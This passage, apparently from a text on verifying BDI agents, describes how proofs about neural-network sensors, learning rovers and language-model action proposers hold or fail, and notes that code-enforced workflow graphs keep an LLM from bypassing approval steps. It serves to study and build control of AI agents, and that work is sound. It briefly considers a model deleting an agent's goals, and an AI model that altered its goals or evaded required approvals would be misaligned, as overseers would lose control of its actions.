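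In the braking example, replacing the sensor with a neural network changes only the evidence for premise 1. The agent still brakes whenever the network reports an obstacle. But if the network detected 990 of 1,000 obstacles in tests, premise 1 is false as written, and we can no longer derive that the car never collides. We can estimate that the network misses about one obstacle in a hundred, if the obstacles on the road resemble those in the tests. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in a hundred obstacles is about 63 per cent, and further checking of the agent program cannot lower it.

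*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) divides a robot's software between a BDI agent and machine learning components. The agent makes the executive decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, and AJPF would check its program. Machine learning handles only narrower tasks, such as classifying images. The paper's example is a rover that takes radiation readings in a nuclear waste store and must keep its distance from the storage drums.

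All information passes through the agent and a component that explains its decisions. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report that the waypoint is too close to a drum. Such a question tests one instruction in one situation, whereas AJPF could check that the agent never chooses a waypoint it believes to be too close. Neither would show that the rover's map is correct. The paper proposes an architecture that had not yet been built, so it contains no verification results.

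Learning can also change the agent itself. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a Mars rover that detects when one of its actions repeatedly fails, for example because a part has worn out. The rover first searches its existing actions for a replacement. If it finds none, it learns a new description of what the action does, and a planner repairs the affected plans. AJPF would check the repaired program before the rover uses it.

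This is also a research plan. The environment model determines what such a check would establish. In an unrestricted environment, AJPF does not rely on the learned description, so a mistake in that description cannot invalidate a proof that the rover never enters an area it believes to be dangerous. A proof that the rover eventually reaches its destination would have to assume that its actions work, so a mistake in the description could invalidate it. Stringer and colleagues note that the learning algorithms cannot be verified directly, and that a controlled stop would be better where learning from failure is unsafe, as with drones.

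The same treatment works when a language model proposes an agent's actions. Suppose one replaces the planning rules of our cleaning agent. At each step the model names one of the four actions, and a small program performs the action if its precondition holds. We can treat the proposals as unrestricted inputs. Our proof of blind commitment used only the four actions, not the planning rules, so it still holds. Whatever the model proposes, the agent keeps the goal `clean1` until it believes room 1 is clean. The proof would no longer apply if the model could edit the agent's beliefs or goals directly, for example by deleting a goal.

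Likewise, if the code enforces a workflow graph like those in *Agentproof*, nothing a language model outputs inside the workflow can bypass an approval step that the graph requires.

"Eventually both rooms are clean" is false for the new agent, because the language model may propose `moveR` and `moveL` forever. Tests might show that this is rare, but they couldn't prove that it never happens. We can make the property true by changing the surrounding program so that the old planning rules take over and finish cleaning if ten proposals in a row fail to get a room clean, or if the model doesn't respond in time. From any state the agent can be in by then, the rules need at most four cycles, so both rooms eventually become clean even if every proposal is useless. The developers would still need tests to find out whether the language model saves any time.
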